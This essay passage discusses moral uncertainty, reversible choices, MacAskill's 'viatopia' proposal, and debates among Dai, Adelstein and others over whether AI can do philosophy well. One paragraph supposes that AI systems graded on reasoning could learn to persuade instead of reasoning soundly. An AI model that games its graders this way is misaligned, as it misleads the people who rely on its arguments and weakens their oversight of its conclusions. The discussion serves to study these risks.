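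The measure about default settings is probably the easiest to start with. If a company's product flatters users unless they object, many will never object. A less flattering default would protect even users who never think about the setting. The measure about wise people is harder because others would have to recognise wisdom, and followers of a confident extremist also believe they have found a wise leader. Christiano's list does not depend on any one measure, though, so the other three could still work if people failed to identify who is wise.

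### Keeping choices open

People can weaken premise 5 by preferring steps they can undo while they are unsure what is right. A common approach to moral uncertainty is to estimate how good each option would be under each moral view, then weight those estimates by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a player is deciding what to do with the creatures in Dai's game and thinks there is a 20% chance that the creatures matter morally. The values below are invented and are relative to keeping the game running.

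| Option | If the creatures do not matter | If they matter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save it and stop | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Delete it | 10 | −100 | −12 |

Saving the game costs a little for storage but greatly reduces the damage from a mistake. With these figures, it is better than deleting the game whenever there is more than a 2% chance that the creatures matter. The −2 is correct only if someone later finds out whether they matter and resumes the game if they do. If nobody investigates, saving the game may in practice be no different from deleting it.

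The method can also give too much weight to unlikely views with enormous stakes. If the player gave a probability of just 0.01% to a view on which deletion does a million units of harm, that view alone would lower deletion's expected value by 100 units. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The high-stakes view would have only one delegate in ten thousand, too few to dictate the result. But the player would still have to decide how probable each view was, and in unfamiliar cases those judgements may be as unreliable as any others.

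A society could apply the same caution to its whole future. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that it aim for *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which it is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He defines viatopia as a state whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. He compares a society in need of viatopia to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to survey the land before choosing a route.

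MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopian planning and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopian planners choose a final destination that later generations usually find appalling. Solving urgent problems one at a time does not tell people whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. Viatopia would have resources that are useful for almost any goal, such as knowledge, wealth and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, and help better arguments win. The proposal is mainly an attack on premises 4 and 5.

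David Mathers, a reader of the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. One possible answer is that the travellers can recognise higher ground without knowing where they should end up. This is more convincing for avoiding war than for helping the better arguments win, because, as Dai objected, people disagree about which arguments are better. He added that competition for status might remain an obstacle however much philosophy and technology improved, since people lower their own status by talking about that competition.

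Another reader suggested that well-regulated markets might be enough to create a viatopia, citing theorems he took to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that the first of these proves only that nobody could gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. The reader agreed that the design would have to include redistribution.

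MacAskill also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared this to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation and left room for experiments. But institutions that are hard to overturn can also protect moral errors. The Constitution of 1787, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the slave trade. Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, but only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

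### Getting help from AI

AI systems that were good at philosophy could counter premise 4 directly by finding moral errors before people made them permanent. In 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about topics including whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai had been warning for several years that it might. Developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with fast feedback that is easy to obtain, and philosophy offers little of either. Developers also don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so they cannot program it in directly.

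In 2018 Dai compared this with the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to classify problems by difficulty. Problems near the bottom have answers that are easy to check once found, such as a completed sudoku. He thought several approaches to aligning AI would mainly speed up progress on questions resembling these. If important philosophical questions resemble harder problems, or nobody can state them precisely enough to classify, AI would speed up technology much more than philosophy. It might also slow philosophy down by making bad arguments more persuasive.

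Dai recognised that AI might instead speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers mostly don't have to wait for experiments. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, uses the same point in *Can AI do philosophy?* to argue that progress could be quick. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that even an AI that failed would probably get closer to them than humans do.

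He also points out that people already know things they cannot check, for instance that stars still exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Evolution did not select people for knowing such things, so he thinks AI could learn to reason about them too, especially if developers trained it to. The analogy is weaker for ethics. Most people agree about the stars, but when they disagree about a moral question, developers would not know which answers to reward.

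One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to produce better systems. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The idea assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of Derek Parfit can. In Forethought's interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. If graders at one level mistake persuasiveness for quality, the next generation will learn to persuade, and may repeat the error when it grades the one after. They also discussed the risk that people would reject moral conclusions because they seem weird, and settle permanently for mediocre ones.

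The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a different test. Developers would train many systems with different rules for reasoning, such as how much to trust intuitions or value simplicity. They would see which rules worked best on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics and forecasting, then put the moral questions to the most successful systems. This could eliminate many bad ways of reasoning. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about ethics, like the two rules for valuing comfort that agreed on every familiar case. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right moral answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and suggests combining the views of several systems. But if those systems all learned from similar human writing, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

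A more cautious plan is to use AI as an assistant that has no moral goals of its own. One philosopher who moved into AI safety imagines a system that sets out every view on a question, along with the best objections, replies and further objections. He thinks this would greatly speed up philosophy, since human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of these arguments.

Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, the tenth step has about 59,000 replies and the twentieth has 3.5 billion. Someone has to judge which ones matter, and philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. As new technology raised more urgent questions, people would be tempted to let AI give the final answers. The assistant could still help without settling a dispute, for example by finding an objection that everyone had missed.

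If people handed all decisions over to AI, the quality of its philosophy would matter even more. An essay on Forethought's site considers the worry that AI pursuing the good might create a future alien to human values. It suggests a deal in which current human values govern nearby space and AI pursues the greatest possible value farther away. This would protect people who distrust the AI's conclusions, but most of the future would still depend on those conclusions being right.

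Dai therefore gives priority to metaphilosophy. A convincing account of good philosophical reasoning would let people check an AI's moral arguments instead of judging them by how persuasive they are. Critics have replied that there may be no correct account to find. If so, people would have to choose how to reason about philosophical questions, and that is a reason not to leave the choice to AI by default.

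In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades and so might require a long pause in AI development. He also worries about starting a movement to solve these problems without saying early on that they may be unsolvable in the time available. Its members could come to depend on their supposed solutions for income and status, and become overconfident in those solutions.
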